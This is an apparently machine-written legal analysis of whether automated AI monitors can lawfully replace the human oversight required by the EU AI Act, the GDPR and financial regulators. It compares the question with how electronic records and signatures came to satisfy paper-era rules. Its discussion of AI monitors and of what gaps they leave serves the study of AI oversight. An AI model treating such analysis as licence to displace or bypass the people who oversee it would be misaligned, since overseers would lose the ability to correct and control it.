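# When automated oversight can legally replace the human oversight that AI law requires

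## What human-oversight laws require and what replacing a person would mean

A human-oversight requirement is a legal duty to ensure that a natural person (a human being, not a company or machine) can monitor, review, decide on or stop what an AI system does. Such duties are common. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a study of how law places people inside automated decisions, cites the scholar Ben Green's count of more than forty policies that prescribe human oversight of algorithms in government alone. Lawmakers who write these duties assume that people have time to check the system's decisions. But AI systems now often make too many decisions, too quickly, for people to check, so the organisations using them have a strong reason to hand the checking to other software.

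Suppose a bank uses an AI system to score loan applications. A second AI system checks every score for errors and signs of discrimination, and blocks those that look wrong. No employee opens a file unless a customer complains. If a regulator asks which person oversees the scoring, the bank cannot name one, although it can show that the second system checks every application, at any hour, by the same criteria.

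Financial regulators already face versions of this problem. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), a global standard setter, wrote in draft guidance of June 2026 that real-time human monitoring of AI agents (systems that plan and carry out tasks themselves) becomes impractical as their use grows. An agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps and go wrong at any of them, and the FSB accepted that catching those errors may take another AI. But its final guidance in October put more emphasis on human oversight. According to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), a Reuters report, the FSB now wants more intensive human oversight of higher-risk uses and clear triggers for when an agent must seek human approval. It also dropped a recommendation that firms treat AI as "synthetic employees". In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller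 of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued a framework for its examiners in November. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that a bank may classify the risk of an AI use partly by the degree of human oversight. Such guidance is not statute, however, and what a bank has to show depends on how the legislature worded the duty.

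### Three ways of drafting the duty

Some laws require that a person be able to intervene. The leading example is Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI. The official text on the European Commission's website requires that natural persons can effectively oversee high-risk systems while those systems are in use. The provider, which develops the system and places it on the market, must build it so that the overseers can understand its limits, override its output and stop it. The deployer then uses the system under its own authority. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a formal model of penalties for failed oversight, interprets Article 14 as requiring a human who can override the system, not merely one who is present. The Commission's draft guidelines apply the same reasoning to which systems count as high-risk, where adding a person does not change the classification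 if that person cannot in fact overturn the output. A bank employee with the tools and authority to reverse any score might meet a duty of this type even if she seldom reversed one.

Other laws require a person to take part in the decision. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions with significant effects that are "based solely on automated processing". *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026), which classifies the ways people are involved in AI systems, notes that readers widely take this to require a human within the decision itself. An employee's power to reverse scores would not help the bank here if it went unused, because the software would still have decided alone.

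The strictest laws specify who must decide, as Article 14(5) of the AI Act does for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two natural persons with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law may lift this requirement as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

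All of these provisions are law, but Article 14 does not yet bind anyone. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The Commission's consolidated text of that date marks amended passages and shows none in Article 14. The regulation did change the dates for the high-risk rules, which the leasing federation Leaseurope gives as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products. Credit scoring and remote biometric identification fall under the earlier date. Article 22 of the GDPR has applied since 2018, and Baum and Laux still treated the wording quoted above as current law in March 2026.

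### Gates, switches and alerts

Writers on oversight usually describe a person as "in the loop" or "on the loop", but they define these terms differently. Crootof and colleagues count anyone who can intervene in an individual decision as in the loop, including some people whom others would describe as on the loop. The FSB's draft uses "human-in-the-loop" only when a human approves every decision, and "human-on-the-loop" when a human intervenes at intervals or only where necessary.

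Baum and Laux offer a cleaner test, which is whether the system would still produce a decision without the person. If not, the person is a gate, and so in the loop. If the system would continue by default, the person is a switch, able to redirect the process but not needed to run it, and so on the loop. Someone whose sign-off is mandatory is a gate, however routine the sign-off has become. Someone who has a short window to veto an action before the system executes it is a switch. By this test, Article 22, as most people read it, requires a gate, while the general duty in Article 14 requires a switch and Article 14(5) requires two gates in a row.

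People can also intervene before, during or after a system acts. In Baum and Laux's example of a self-driving car, the occupant can override the route while the car is moving. Nobody can react fast enough to correct emergency braking, but a person can set its sensitivity beforehand and revise the setting after seeing how the car behaves. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) builds on this idea, arguing that setting limits for AI agents in advance is, at least on its face, compatible with Article 14. The argument would suit the bank, since its managers presumably chose the monitor's rules. But the paper also notes that Article 26(2) of the Act requires deployers to assign oversight to natural persons with the necessary skills, so somebody has to hold that job even if nobody watches live.

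Automated oversight is software, often itself an AI system, that checks, flags, blocks or approves what another AI system does. In AI-assisted oversight, the software informs or alerts a person, who makes the decision. In AI-run oversight, such as the bank's monitor, the software decides by itself, and no person acts in the individual case.

Alert-triggered human review lies between the two. Software screens everything, and a person looks only at what it flags. The FSB's draft calls a similar arrangement "AI-in-the-loop" and describes it as keeping humans in control, which is true of the cases that raise an alert. Imagine that the bank handles 10,000 applications a day and scores 100 of them wrongly. The monitor flags 300 files, including 80 of the wrong ones, and an employee reviews all 300 without a mistake. She corrects 80 errors, but she could not have found the other 20 because they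 are among the 9,700 files that nobody opened. A better monitor might catch them, and so might checking unflagged files at random, much as the FSB's draft describes staff spot-checking the output of generative AI. In law, then, alert-triggered review is two arrangements, AI-assisted for the flagged files and AI-run for the rest. A duty that a person take part in each decision could be met for the 300 flagged files and broken for the other 9,700.

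### What the person is there for

Whether software can replace a person depends on what the person was supposed to do, and Crootof and colleagues complain that policymakers rarely specify this. They list nine roles, and one person may fill several at once.

| Role | What the person contributes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Catches errors and bias, and adjusts for unusual cases | An official checks a fraud accusation before the agency acts on it |
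| Resilience | Takes over or shuts down when the system fails | A pilot flies the plane after the autopilot malfunctions |
| Justificatory | Gives reasons that the affected person can accept or contest | An employer explains a dismissal |
| Dignitary | Treats the affected person as a person and not as a data record | A defendant faces a human judge at sentencing |
| Accountability | Answers for the outcome | A doctor with the final say over software's advice is responsible for the treatment |
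| Stand-in | Shows that somebody has done something about automation | An employee ticks a box on each automated decision |
| Friction | Slows the process down | A trader must approve each high-speed trade |
| "Warm body" | Keeps a human job in existence | A driver stays in an automated truck |
| Interface | Helps people deal with the system | A tax adviser enters a client's details and explains the result |

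Software has its best chance of replacing a person in the corrective role, because its error rate can be compared with a person's. Michigan's unemployment agency ran a system called MIDAS that flagged people for fraud, sent questionnaires to mailboxes they often did not monitor, and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds when they did not answer, all without human involvement. A later audit found that 93 percent of its findings were wrong, compared with 44 percent when a human reviewer took part. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap does not precisely measure the reviewers' effect. The state settled a class action by promising to involve a person in every fraud determination, but a good automated checker might well do better than the reviewers, since 44 percent of the findings they took part in were wrong.

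Other corrections depend on facts missing from the system's data. Crootof and colleagues describe software that estimates the risk of a treatment on the assumption that blood transfusions are available. A doctor who knows that the patient is a Jehovah's Witness will adjust the estimate. An automated monitor working from the same records as the software would probably approve the unadjusted estimate.

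A person whose role is to justify decisions needs to understand how the system reached them but, unlike a person who corrects errors, does not need the power to change them. Software that generates explanations could provide some of that understanding, but it is less certain that people would accept the reasons. Crootof and colleagues cite a study by Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman in which people saw decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved, although the source of the data mattered far more.

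People disagree about what dignity requires, and whether software can replace a person depends on which version of the dignity argument a court adopts. On the strong version, an important decision about a human being shows respect only if another human being makes it, so no software can qualify, however accurate it is. On the weaker version, the person matters because of what she does, such as hearing the applicant's side or weighing individual circumstances, which leaves open whether something else could do the same. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, an article on oversight and fairness in the AI Act, give the example of a teacher who talks to a failing student, finds out about a learning disability or trouble at home, and offers more time or another form of exam. They regard this kind of empathy as distinctly human. They also argue that societies may deliberately keep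 people in oversight even if automating it becomes technically feasible.

Accountability may not require a human reviewer for each decision. Corrêa and colleagues point out that an AI system cannot be held liable because it has no legal personality. However, a company and its directors have legal personality and can be held liable. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports executives of the Bank of England and the FSB suggesting that overall accountability matters more than a human in the loop. If they are right, the bank could drop its case-by-case reviewer and still have somebody to answer for the results. The reviewer may also be a poor guarantee of accountability. Crootof and colleagues warn of the "liability sponge", a worker who takes the blame for decisions that she had no real power to affect.

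For a few roles, substitution makes no sense because it defeats the purpose of requiring a person. If human approval is meant to delay a trade, a monitor that clears the trade in a millisecond removes that delay. Replacing truck drivers with software likewise undermines a rule meant to keep them employed.

### Three legal routes to a substitute

Even an automated monitor that did everything a human reviewer did would need legal acceptance. The least formal route is for a court or regulator to interpret the existing text as covering the substitute. Commercial law offers a model called functional equivalence, which involves identifying the purposes of a required form and accepting another means that meets stated criteria for serving them. This method let electronic messages satisfy rules written for paper. How far interpretation can go depends on the drafting. A law that requires a system to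 be "effectively overseen" leaves room for argument about how much of the work software may do, but one that requires "at least two natural persons" leaves very little.

A legislature can enact a deeming rule, which treats a requirement as met when specified conditions hold. For example, the rule could count an automated monitor that has passed a prescribed test as one of the two people who must confirm a biometric match. A court could not easily reach that result by interpreting the current law.

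The remaining route is a presumption of conformity, under which anyone who follows a recognised standard is treated as complying with the law unless someone proves otherwise. A legislature can attach a similar presumption to an official approval. The AI Act uses presumptions for European harmonised standards, and *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) identifies prEN 18229-1 as the draft standard meant to put the Act's rules on logging, transparency and human oversight into practice. The paper also argues that the technology may not be ready, because Article 14 requires agentic systems to settle the form of oversight instance by instance and no existing tool for controlling agents while they run does that. A presumption would also leave the underlying duty in place, so a regulator could still prove that nobody was able to oversee the system.

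Each claim that software has replaced the required person therefore raises the same three questions: what the human act was for, whether the substitute achieves that purpose, and who had the authority to decide that it does. The legal text sometimes helps identify the purpose. Under Article 14(2), oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Corrêa and colleagues note that this provision does not mention human autonomy, which much of the literature treats as a purpose of oversight. The bank could use the provision's wording to argue that its monitor guards against those risks better than a tired employee, and its test results might support this. But those results would not entitle the bank to decide for itself that the legislature required a person only to catch errors.

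## Electronic records and signatures: how a new form satisfied an old rule

Commercial lawyers have already had to answer these three questions about paper. By the 1980s companies were sending orders, invoices and contract terms between computers, but many statutes governing their dealings still required "writing", a "signature" or an "original". A court that took those words literally could refuse to enforce a contract that both sides had plainly agreed to, simply because it was electronic.

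Some of the rules date back to England's Statute of Frauds of 1677, passed at a time when dishonest witnesses could easily invent a promise. It required several kinds of important contract to be in writing, including the guarantee, a promise to pay somebody else's debt if that person does not. According to an article on Mondaq, a guarantee is still unenforceable in most Australian jurisdictions unless it is in writing and the guarantor or an agent has signed it.

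The requirement of an original was the hardest to meet. If an original is the object on which somebody first recorded the information, the recipient of an electronic message never has one, because they always receive a copy.

The most widely used answer came from the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), which drafts commercial rules for states to adopt. In 1996 it approved a Model Law on Electronic Commerce, which it published with a Guide for legislatures (UNCITRAL, 1999). The Model Law applies to any "data message", meaning information that people or machines create, send, receive or store by electronic, optical or similar means, including emails, telexes and faxes.

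The drafters chose to ask directly whether a new medium does what paper did, though they had simpler options. They could have told states to repeal their paper requirements, but then whatever those requirements protected would have been lost. They could also have expanded the definition of "writing", as the UN's 1980 convention on international sales does to include telegrams and telexes, but that would have admitted a new medium without checking whether it served the same purposes as paper.

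### The method in four steps

The first step is to list what the old form does. UNCITRAL's Guide gives eleven reasons why national laws require writing. Paper provides tangible evidence that the parties meant to bind themselves, and it helps them understand what they are committing to. Everyone can read it, it stays the same over time, and each side can keep a copy. It can be signed, and courts and public authorities accept it. It also fixes the author's final intention, is easy to store, and lets tax officials and auditors check what happened. In some cases, a legal right does not exist until there is a written document.

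The drafter then decides which of these functions a particular rule requires. A rule requiring only "writing" involves fewer functions than one requiring a "signed original", even though the same sheet of paper might satisfy both.

Next, the chosen functions have to become criteria that a court can apply to something other than paper. The Model Law's criteria name no technology because the drafters feared that a list of approved techniques would tie the law to the state of computing in 1996.

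Finally, the legislature gives legal effect to whatever meets the criteria. The Model Law does this with a deeming rule. Where the law requires writing, for example, "that requirement is met by a data message" if the message meets the criteria. The paper rule remains in force, and anyone who prefers paper can still use it.

Listing and selecting the old form's functions establishes what it was for, applying the criteria tests the substitute, and the enactment authorizes it. Of these steps, the bank with the automated monitor has so far done only the testing.

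The Guide also warns those using this method that an electronic message is not equivalent to a paper document merely because it carries the same words, since it differs in kind and may not do everything that paper does. But it adds that the law should not hold electronic messages to stricter standards than paper. Applied to human oversight, this would mean that a regulator should not insist on an error-free monitor where the human reviewers also made errors.

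### Why "writing" requires so little

Under the general principle in Article 5 of the Model Law, nobody may deny information legal effect "solely on the grounds that it is in the form of a data message". Because of the word "solely", a court can still reject an electronic contract for fraud or for failing some other requirement.

Under Article 6, a message satisfies a requirement for writing if the information in it is "accessible so as to be usable for subsequent reference". "Accessible" means that somebody can read and interpret the data, so a company may have to keep the software that opens it. "Usable" covers use by computers as well as by people. The drafters preferred "subsequent reference" to "durability" and "non-alterability", which they thought too harsh, and to "readability" and "intelligibility", which they thought too subjective.

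This is far less than a good paper contract provides, but the law has never required that much of paper. Under some existing definitions, a note in pencil counts as "writing" even though it can be erased. So does a sheet with no date, signature or identifiable author, even if a judge would give it little weight as evidence. A forged document is still a written one. If Article 6 had demanded permanence or proof of authorship, it would have held email to a stricter standard than paper.

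Legislatures that want more than plain "writing" use stronger terms, such as "signed writing", "signed original" or "authenticated legal act". The Guide treats these as layers of requirements, with "writing" as the minimum. Requiring "writing" to perform all eleven functions would have erased the differences between the layers.

Because the drafters chose the minimum, they decided to leave out the role of writing as evidence in tax law and as a warning in civil law. A state may, however, exclude particular rules from Article 6 when it enacts the text.

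The bank could use part of this reasoning. If a law would accept an inattentive employee who approves every score, a regulator has little basis for demanding that the monitor perform as well as an attentive employee. But the minimum depends on the particular rule, and a rule that people must be able to oversee a system "effectively" sets a higher standard than a rule that requires "writing".

### Signatures and originals

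The drafters listed three main functions of a signature: it identifies a person, makes it certain that the person was personally involved in signing, and links the person to the content of the document. A signature may also show that somebody meant to be bound, claimed authorship, or was in a certain place at a certain time.

Article 7 reduces this list to two functions by requiring a method that identifies the signer and indicates their approval of the information. The method must also be "as reliable as was appropriate" for the purpose of the message, given all the circumstances and any agreement between the parties. Article 7 does not make personal involvement a separate criterion, although it is the item on the list that most resembles human oversight. The drafters evidently thought that identity and approval were enough for commerce.

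The Guide suggests fourteen factors for judging whether a method was reliable enough. They include the size of the transaction, how often the parties deal with each other, the sophistication of their equipment, trade custom, insurance against unauthorised messages, and the cost of a better method. For example, a click might be reliable enough for a routine order of printer paper but not for the sale of a ship.

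Article 8 replaces the idea of an original with two requirements. There must be reliable assurance that the information has kept its integrity since it first took final form, and, where the law requires a person to present the information, it must be possible to display it. Integrity means the content is complete and unaltered, apart from endorsements and the ordinary changes that occur when computers send, store or display data.

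A certificate of weight for a cargo shows why an electronic record can satisfy a rule that requires an original. A buyer insists on the original because a dishonest seller could change the figure on a copy without leaving a trace. The buyer needs the true figure, and a method that reveals any alteration protects it even if the buyer never holds the original paper.

### A test that let people escape their own signatures

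The reliability standard in Article 7, "as reliable as was appropriate", was sensibly meant to make courts consider more than the technology. The explanatory note in UNCITRAL's *United Nations Convention on the Use of Electronic Communications in International Contracts* (2007) describes a worry that some courts would recognise only high-security signatures, even where the parties had agreed on something simpler.

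But the same words gave dishonest parties an argument for escaping their contracts. A buyer whose electronic order has become a bad deal because prices fell might admit sending the order, admit meaning it, and agree that nobody has altered it. Under Article 7, the buyer can still argue that the method of signing was not reliable enough for an order of that size, so the order does not meet the law's signature requirement. The signer could not have known in advance whether the method was reliable enough, because a judge applies the fourteen factors only after a dispute has begun. Outsiders might use the argument too, such as a trustee in bankruptcy who wants a contract to fail although neither party has any doubts about it.

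Handwritten signatures don't have to pass any such reliability test. A cross in pencil on a paper napkin can be a valid signature, and anyone who thinks it too risky can ask for something better. The drafters of Canada's Uniform Electronic Commerce Act left a general reliability test out of their rule on signatures because they thought it would make the Act less neutral between media.

In 2010 the Federal Court of Australia held in *GetUp v Electoral Commissioner* that only a court, not the body receiving an electronic signature, could determine under this test whether the method was reliable.

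The 2005 Convention, which according to UNCITRAL came into force on 1 March 2013, fixed this defect. Article 9(3) still accepts a method that is appropriately reliable, but it also accepts one that is proven, "by itself or together with further evidence", to have in fact identified the party and indicated that party's intention. So the buyer who admits the order now loses, even if the method was unreliable in principle. The Convention also replaced "approval" with "intention", because some people, such as notaries, sign documents without approving their content.

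UNCITRAL (2026) keeps both alternatives in a draft that would consolidate its electronic commerce texts. They apply to nearly every rule of functional equivalence except the one on writing. The draft also keeps a third mechanism, taken from a 2022 model law. A public authority can assess a trust service in advance, such as a company that certifies signatures, and the service's methods are then presumed reliable.

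Proof in fact would be harder for the bank to use than for the parties to a contract. A court can establish later who sent an order and what the sender meant, using emails, witnesses and conduct. If the monitor blocked a wrong score, the bank can prove that too. But to prove that the monitor was right to let a score through, someone would have to examine the application, and nobody has done that.

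### Enactments in the United States and the European Union

Not all legislatures copied the reliability test. A UNCITRAL background paper sorts national laws into three groups. Minimalist laws give some legal status to every kind of electronic signature, technology-specific laws favour particular techniques, and two-tier laws combine the two approaches.

The United States went further towards minimalism than the Model Law. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA), a model statute for the states, came from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws in 1999. Congress followed with the federal E-SIGN Act. Hays, in *The E-Sign Act of 2000*, calls the Act a triumph of function over form and recounts that President Clinton signed the bill on 30 June 2000 by inserting a signature card into a computer.

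E-SIGN's main provision resembles Article 5. Under it, nobody may deny a signature, contract or record legal effect "solely because it is in electronic form" (U.S. Code, 2023). UETA also provides that an electronic record satisfies a law requiring a written record, and that an electronic signature satisfies a law requiring a signature.

Neither Act requires the method to be reliable, but the signer must intend to sign. Under UETA, an electronic signature can be a sound, a symbol or a process, as long as it has a connection with the record and a person used it "with the intent to sign". Project Finance's *Governments Start To Address Legal Issues Raised By E-Trading* gives as examples a typed name at the end of an email and a click on "I agree".

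The Acts impose other conditions. UETA applies only between parties who have agreed to deal electronically, but their agreement can be inferred from the circumstances, according to the commentary that the Alaska Legislature (2003) considered. Under E-SIGN, a court may refuse to enforce an electronic record if the people entitled to keep it cannot store and accurately reproduce it (U.S. Code). This condition is close to the Model Law's test for writing.

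A rule based on intention can still exclude things that look like signatures. Law360 describes two New York cases decided under the state's own rules on written contracts. In *Parma Tile v. Short*, the state's highest court held that a sender had not signed a document, which the recipient regarded as a guarantee, when a fax machine automatically printed the sender's name on it. In *Page v. Muze*, an appellate court held that an email signature block was not enough on its own. The underlying objection is that somebody sets up a fax header or signature block once, and it then appears on every message, whether or not the sender means to be bound by that message. Law360 dates a change in the New York courts' approach to 2004.

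The EU's eIDAS Regulation of 2014 gives electronic signatures legal effect in two tiers. Article 25 forbids courts to reject a signature solely because it is electronic or because it falls short of the highest grade. Only that grade, the qualified electronic signature, automatically has the same legal effect as a handwritten signature. To produce one, the signer must use a device and a certificate provider that meet the Regulation's requirements. The signature must be uniquely linked to the signer, under the signer's sole control with a high level of confidence, and connected to the data so that any later change is detectable. National law determines the legal effect of signatures below that grade.

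The American approach makes signing easy and leaves problems of proof for any later dispute, while the European approach requires people who want certainty to secure it before they sign. The European approach is probably the better precedent for automated oversight, because regulators need to know whether a monitor is acceptable before it approves large numbers of applications. But it depends on a system of certificates, devices and supervised providers, and someone would have to build an equivalent for automated oversight.

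### A typed name on an emailed guarantee

Suppose Marta owns a furniture company. A timber supplier in another country will not deliver on credit, so she sends an email promising to pay the €40,000 invoice herself if the company does not. She types her full name at the end. The company fails, the supplier asks her to pay, and she says she never signed a written guarantee. Whether she has to pay depends on which test the court applies.

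| Test | Does the email pass? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Model Law, Article 5 | Yes | The court cannot reject the guarantee merely because it is an email |
| Model Law, Article 6 (writing) | Yes | The supplier can open and read the message again |
| Model Law, Article 7 (signature) | Uncertain | The name identifies Marta and shows her approval, but a typed name may not be reliable enough for €40,000 |
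| Model Law, Article 8 (original) | Only with further evidence, if the law demands an original at all | The supplier needs a reliable assurance that nobody has changed the text |
| 2005 Convention, Article 9(3) | Yes, if the supplier proves that Marta sent it and meant it | Proof in fact makes general reliability irrelevant |
| E-SIGN and UETA | Yes, if she typed her name in order to sign | Intention is enough, and the parties had been dealing by email |
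| eIDAS | Not automatically | A typed name is not a qualified signature, so national law decides its effect |

Under Article 7, Marta could point to the amount, how easily anybody can type her name, and the modest cost of a better method. The supplier could reply that the two businesses had traded by email for years and that other firms in the timber trade do the same. A judge might reasonably decide for either side, even though nobody in the case doubts that Marta wrote the email.

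The Convention does not fully settle the matter if Marta says that an employee sent the message from her computer. Her identity as the signer is then in dispute, and the supplier has to prove it with other evidence, such as a later phone call in which she mentioned the guarantee. The supplier has to do the same under the American Acts, where a typed name can count as a signature but must still be shown to be Marta's.

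The New York cases would help her if she had not typed her name and the email had carried only an automatic signature block. A promise sent through an app that deletes messages after the recipient reads them might not meet even the low standard for writing.

A UK court accepted a series of informal emails as meeting the writing requirement for a guarantee, according to Mondaq's article, although the last email did not itself mention the guarantee. The article also warns that putting your name in an email can count as signing. The EU has been more protective of private individuals. Its 2000 directive on electronic commerce lets member states exclude guarantees from their rules on electronic contracts when the guarantor is acting outside a trade, business or profession.

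### Making people stop and think

Marta may have written her email in thirty seconds. None of the tests in the table checks whether she thought about it first, yet getting people to think before they sign may be one reason the law required a signed document.

The American legal scholar Lon Fuller gave the standard account of such purposes in "Consideration and Form" (1941). The article is about consideration, the rule in English and American law that a court will enforce a promise only if it is part of an exchange. In the passage in Open Casebook's *Formalism in Our Law of Contracts*, Fuller separates two kinds of objection to enforcing a promise of a gift. The first concerns how the person made the promise, for example on impulse or without a reliable witness. A formality such as a seal can remove that objection, but not the second, which is that such promises matter too little to justify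 the trouble of enforcing them.

CALI's *Bargain or Gift?*, a teaching text, lists four functions that Fuller attributed to legal form. Form proves that an agreement exists (the evidentiary function), makes people pause (cautionary), discourages rash commitments (deterrent), and gives people a recognised way to show that a promise is meant to have legal force (channelling). Other writers count the cautionary and deterrent functions as one. Fuller's example of the cautionary function was the wax seal. Melting the wax and pressing the stamp into it made people aware that they were doing something serious.

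Electronic forms provide evidence very well, often better than paper. They are less reliable at making people cautious, because their main attraction is that they take so little effort. Helping people grasp the consequences of a contract is second on UNCITRAL's list of the functions of writing, but the test in Article 6 does not measure it. That was probably a reasonable trade-off in commerce, since a company that signs hundreds of orders a week does not need a formal procedure for each one.

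Paper forms do not always make people careful either. Open Casebook also quotes W. H. Page, who complained in 1920 that courts accepted token payments as consideration, a practice he called "a form as empty as the seal". Temple Law School reports an online experiment in which people promised to divide small sums of money in a certain way and could then change their minds. Most kept their promises with or without a formality. Stating that there had been consideration made no significant difference, but actually receiving between 25 cents and a dollar made people more likely to comply. The stakes were tiny, and the experiment measured whether people kept their promises, not how carefully they made them. Still, it suggests that a formality has more effect when it involves a real act than when it only states that one took place.

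Legislatures that allow electronic forms can add or keep safeguards where they still want people to take care. E-SIGN generally requires consumers' affirmative consent before a business may electronically provide information that the law entitles them to receive in writing. The Act also does not change any rule about how close a warning must be to the thing it concerns. A rule that a person must approve an AI system's action may similarly have two purposes, to create a record of the approval and to make somebody think beforehand. Software can create the record, but the second purpose is not met if the person never sees the case.

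### Who authorised the change and who still signed

National legislatures had to decide whether email was legally as good as paper. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, explains that the Model Law is a guide for legislatures and not a binding treaty. It therefore took effect only where they enacted it, and they could change it as they did so. Businesses could not have settled the question by private agreement, since rules on form usually reflect public policy and bind people whether or not they agree to them. According to UNCITRAL's 2026 note, the parties generally cannot contract out of the provisions on functional equivalence, although their agreement may help to show that a method was reliable.

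Courts sometimes accepted new forms of signature without a statute. Before email, judges in some countries had already accepted stamps, typewritten names and printed letterheads as signatures. In 2001 the Law Commission of England and Wales concluded that existing law could accommodate electronic signatures. These interpretations were possible because the word "signature" had long had a loose meaning.

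The statutes that authorised electronic forms do not authorise anyone to replace a human reviewer. E-SIGN, as printed in the U.S. Code (2015), leaves other legal duties unchanged except for requirements that records "be written, signed, or in nonelectronic form". A duty to have an employee examine a loan application is not such a requirement, so a lender could use E-SIGN to store the employee's decision electronically but not to replace the employee. UNCITRAL's draft consolidated text is more explicit. It would not affect any law on the design, operation or use of automated systems, which fairly describes a human-oversight law.

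Electronic commerce law also required every signature to be linked to a person. Article 7 requires a method that identifies "that person", and the American definition requires a person with intent. Under the Guide, a message that a computer generates without direct human involvement, as some contracting software does, comes from the legal entity on whose behalf the computer operates. The drafters warned against reading the Model Law as making a computer "the subject of rights and obligations". In its 2026 note, UNCITRAL explains that what form requirements protect, mainly the origin and integrity of information, presupposes an identifiable person or a time connected with some action in the life of the document.

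That person can be a company under the Guide's definition, so a bank can be the originator of a message that no employee has read. Under eIDAS, however, only a natural person can create an electronic signature. A company uses an electronic seal, which shows where a document came from and that nobody has altered it. The bank could put such a seal on every decision its monitor approves, which would give a customer strong evidence that the decision came from the bank but no evidence that a human had looked at it.

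## Wills, witnesses, title documents and contracts made by machines

Electronic commerce law suited orders, invoices and ordinary contracts because the parties mainly needed a reliable record of who had agreed to what. Other rules about paper protected interests that a record alone cannot protect, such as the freedom of a person making a will from pressure by relatives, or a buyer's sole claim to a cargo. Legislatures kept some of those rules and replaced others with new mechanisms. When software began to make contracts by itself, UNCITRAL took an approach other than functional equivalence.

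### What E-SIGN leaves out

Section 103 of E-SIGN, as printed in the U.S. Code, exempts nine kinds of document from the Act's main rule. They include wills, family law documents, court papers, and most documents under the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute on commercial dealings that the states have enacted. The Act also exempts notices that a utility will cut off water or power, that a lender or landlord is about to take someone's home, that health or life insurance is ending, or that a product is dangerous. It also exempts papers that must accompany hazardous materials.

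An exemption from E-SIGN means only that nobody can use E-SIGN to override another law that requires paper. It does not forbid the electronic form, so each state can still decide whether to allow electronic wills.

The Act does not explain each exemption, but the purposes of most are easy to work out. A customer who has stopped checking an old email account will miss a notice that the heating is about to be cut off. A firefighter at an overturned truck needs to know what it is carrying even if the driver is unconscious and the phone network is down. In both cases the paper has to reach a particular person or place, so an accurate electronic record stored elsewhere would not help.

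Congress gave the Commerce Department three years to report whether the exemptions were still necessary to protect consumers. It also let a federal agency lift an exemption within its own field if the agency finds, after public comment, that consumers no longer need it and that lifting it will not materially increase their risk of harm. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) carried out the review and invited comments on wills in *The Wills, Codicils, and Testamentary Trusts Exception* (2002). NTIA recommended keeping all nine exemptions. Government Executive's *Administration favors keeping exemptions to e-signature requirements* (2003) reports NTIA's reasoning that areas such as wills, family law and foreclosure involved "high confidentiality and privacy interests" and that businesses were still working out how to protect consumers there.

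These reasons had more to do with the market in 2003 than with any permanent feature of wills or foreclosure notices. The procedure is a useful precedent for human-oversight rules because a legislature could keep the human reviewer for now and name the body that may later decide, based on evidence, that people no longer need one.

The signer of a will is dead when it takes effect, so a court cannot question them the way it can question Marta about her emailed guarantee. Better technology does not remove this difficulty. Under the 2005 Convention, an unreliable electronic signature can still be valid if the other side proves what the signer in fact intended, which is harder when the signer is dead. Lawyers therefore expect the formalities of a will to do more than those of a contract. Besides providing evidence and making people stop and think, they should protect the signer from fraud and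 pressure, and the witnesses provide most of that protection.

Later laws on electronic wills mostly dropped the requirement for paper but still required witnesses. Nevada passed the first such statute in 2001. The Uniform Electronic Wills Act of 2019, a model law for the states, accepts an electronic document that is readable as text when the person signs it, and in its basic form requires two witnesses. Each state chooses whether the witnesses must be in the room or may attend by video.

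Some courts can excuse missing formalities. In *Re Nichol* (2017), the Supreme Court of Queensland accepted an unsent text message on a dead man's phone as his will. The statute allows this when the court is satisfied that the person meant the document to be a will. His widow argued that he had not sent the message because he had not made up his mind. The judge disagreed, but had to infer the man's intentions from the circumstances, and formalities exist to avoid that kind of inquiry.

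### Presence by video

Witnessing rules usually require people to act in each other's "presence", and for centuries that could only mean being physically nearby. The Statute of Frauds required witnesses to a will leaving land to sign in the presence of the person making it. In the English case *Casson v Dade* (1781), a woman signed her will in her lawyer's office, then sat outside in her carriage while the witnesses signed. The court upheld the will because she could have seen them through the window.

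The case suggests that presence meant being able to see, which a video call also allows. But courts and law reformers have often been unwilling to accept witnessing by video without legislation. In 2019 the Law Commission of England and Wales concluded that existing law requires the witness to a deed to be physically present. A witness in the room can see who else is there, can tell that the paper on the table is the one being signed, and can speak to the signer alone.

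Notaries, the officials who certify signatures, faced the same problem. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws addressed notarisation in section 11 of UETA, which lets a notary sign and certify electronically. The section removed the need for ink and a rubber stamp but left the notary's other duties unchanged. The official comment describes a notary who checks a house buyer's identity in person, even though the finished document goes to the seller by email.

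Virginia authorised remote notarisation in 2011, and most states have since followed. The 2018 version of the Revised Uniform Law on Notarial Acts, another model statute, allows a person to appear before the notary by live video and sound. A notary who doesn't already know the person can rely on the oath of a credible witness or on at least two different types of identity proofing, in which an outside service checks personal information against public or private data. The notary must also be able to confirm that they both have the same document, and must make an audio-visual recording of the session and keep it, normally for ten years.

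In some respects this is better than traditional notarisation, which leaves behind a signature, a stamp and perhaps a line in a journal, while a recording lets a judge watch the signer years later. The identity checks, however, are only as reliable as the data and the companies behind them. Wittie and Winn (2000), in *Electronic Records and Signatures under the Federal E-Sign Legislation and the UETA*, made this point about an earlier technology, the cryptographic digital signature. It was very secure in theory, but few of the companies that issued certificates to the public rigorously checked applicants' identities.

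Pressure on the signer is harder to detect by video because the camera shows only part of the room, and someone exerting pressure can stand behind it. Florida law requires the online notary to ask a person signing a will who else is in the room, and it does not let vulnerable adults rely on witnesses who watch by video. England temporarily relaxed its presence requirement during the pandemic by allowing video witnessing of wills, but it still required everyone to sign on paper.

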